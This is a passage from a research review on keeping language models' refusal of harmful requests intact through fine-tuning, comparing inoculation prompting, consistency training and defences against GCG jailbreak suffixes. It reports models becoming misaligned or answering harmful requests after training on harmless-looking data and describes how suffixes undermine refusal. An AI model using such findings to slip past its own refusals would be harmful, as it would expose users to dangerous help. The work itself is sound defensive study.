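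The SafeStyle results are a reason to doubt inoculation. Every request in the style datasets already named the style, as it would under inoculation, yet training on them still weakened refusal of harmful requests for lists. Naming the style in the training prompt may weaken the habit on other requests, but it does little when users name the style too.

Tan and colleagues found the same limit. Inoculated models showed the suppressed trait again when a system prompt evoked it, sometimes even a prompt that the training had not used. Gautam and colleagues reduced misaligned answers to near zero in three models by applying BCT after inoculation. They had each model respond without the inoculation prompt, then trained it to respond the same way with the prompt restored. This also worked for paraphrases of the prompt. Their data was openly harmful, and nobody has a legitimate use for the instruction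 they taught the model to ignore. If the instruction were a request for a list, the same training would make the model ignore it for harmless requests too.

A second doubt is that naming the visible feature may not prevent the harmful behavior learned alongside it. Wichers and colleagues trained a small model on data in which the assistant praised the user and agreed with the user's correct math. Instructions to praise the user reduced the praise in the model's later answers, but most of them did not reduce its agreement with wrong solutions. Similarly, a model might stop writing lists and still comply with harmful requests. Tan and colleagues had more success when they named the harmful behavior. Training GPT-4.1 on harmless but unpopular tastes in art and music made some of its other answers misaligned. A training prompt that described the model as malicious greatly reduced the misalignment,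 while the model kept the unusual tastes.

To preserve refusal, an inoculation prompt would tell the model to answer every request during training. Such prompts work best when they produce the unwanted trait before training. In four of five cases, Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how strongly a prompt produced the unwanted behavior and how well it prevented the model from learning it. But a safety-trained model may not obey an instruction to answer everything. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often failed to produce the unwanted trait, possibly because the model refused.

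The direct evidence on refusal is also discouraging. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, Tan and colleagues' inoculated models gave slightly more harmful answers than models trained on the same insecure code without inoculation, though the difference was not statistically significant. In Wichers and colleagues' tests on the same set, one model answered more harmful requests after inoculation, two answered slightly fewer, and the models trained on toxic replies showed no significant difference. Both teams suggest that safety training could offset the harm, and Tan and colleagues propose doing it after inoculation.

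Inoculation also does not work for a law firm that wants its house style by default. The firm would have to put the instruction back into every prompt to get that style, and the suppressed habits tend to return when the instruction is present.

### Training on the whole table

No published study appears to have trained a model to discount the style features that Zhao and colleagues extracted from suffixes, or to have extended either method to GCG suffixes specifically or to the loss of refusal from harmless fine-tuning. Consistency training could be adapted to the first task by adding the missing harmless requests. With a cue c, such as a suffix that imposes lists, the loss would be

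−log p(refusal | harmful request + c) − log p(list answer | harmless request + c)

The original model can generate both targets. The refusal is its response to the harmful request without the cue, and the list answer is its response to the harmless request with the cue. Training would then enforce consistency only on harmful requests, and the model would still follow the cue on harmless ones.

ACT may have an advantage against suffixes because it moves the hidden state of a prompt with a suffix towards that of the prompt alone, at the last tokens before the reply, where Ben-Tov and colleagues locate the effect of GCG. These are two of the states that Zhao and colleagues compared with their correlation measure. Shah and colleagues found that training on those few tokens can be enough to resist attacks that reword the request. They also found a single direction at that point which controls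 refusal. Adding it to the original model made the model refuse jailbreaks, and at low strengths had little effect on harmless prompts. If refusal can be separated from the rest of the hidden state in this way, a developer might match only the part that controls refusal and leave the part that carries the format alone.

As in adversarial training, developers would have to keep finding new suffixes as the model changed.

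Both versions assume that the model handles the clean prompt well, which may not be true after fine-tuning on harmless data. GPT-4o, for example, answered most plain harmful requests after training on the Structure dataset, so its own responses would not be safe targets. The developer would have to collect refusals from the model before fine-tuning, match them to the style of the fine-tuning data, and mix them in. SafeStyle does much the same with refusals from another model.
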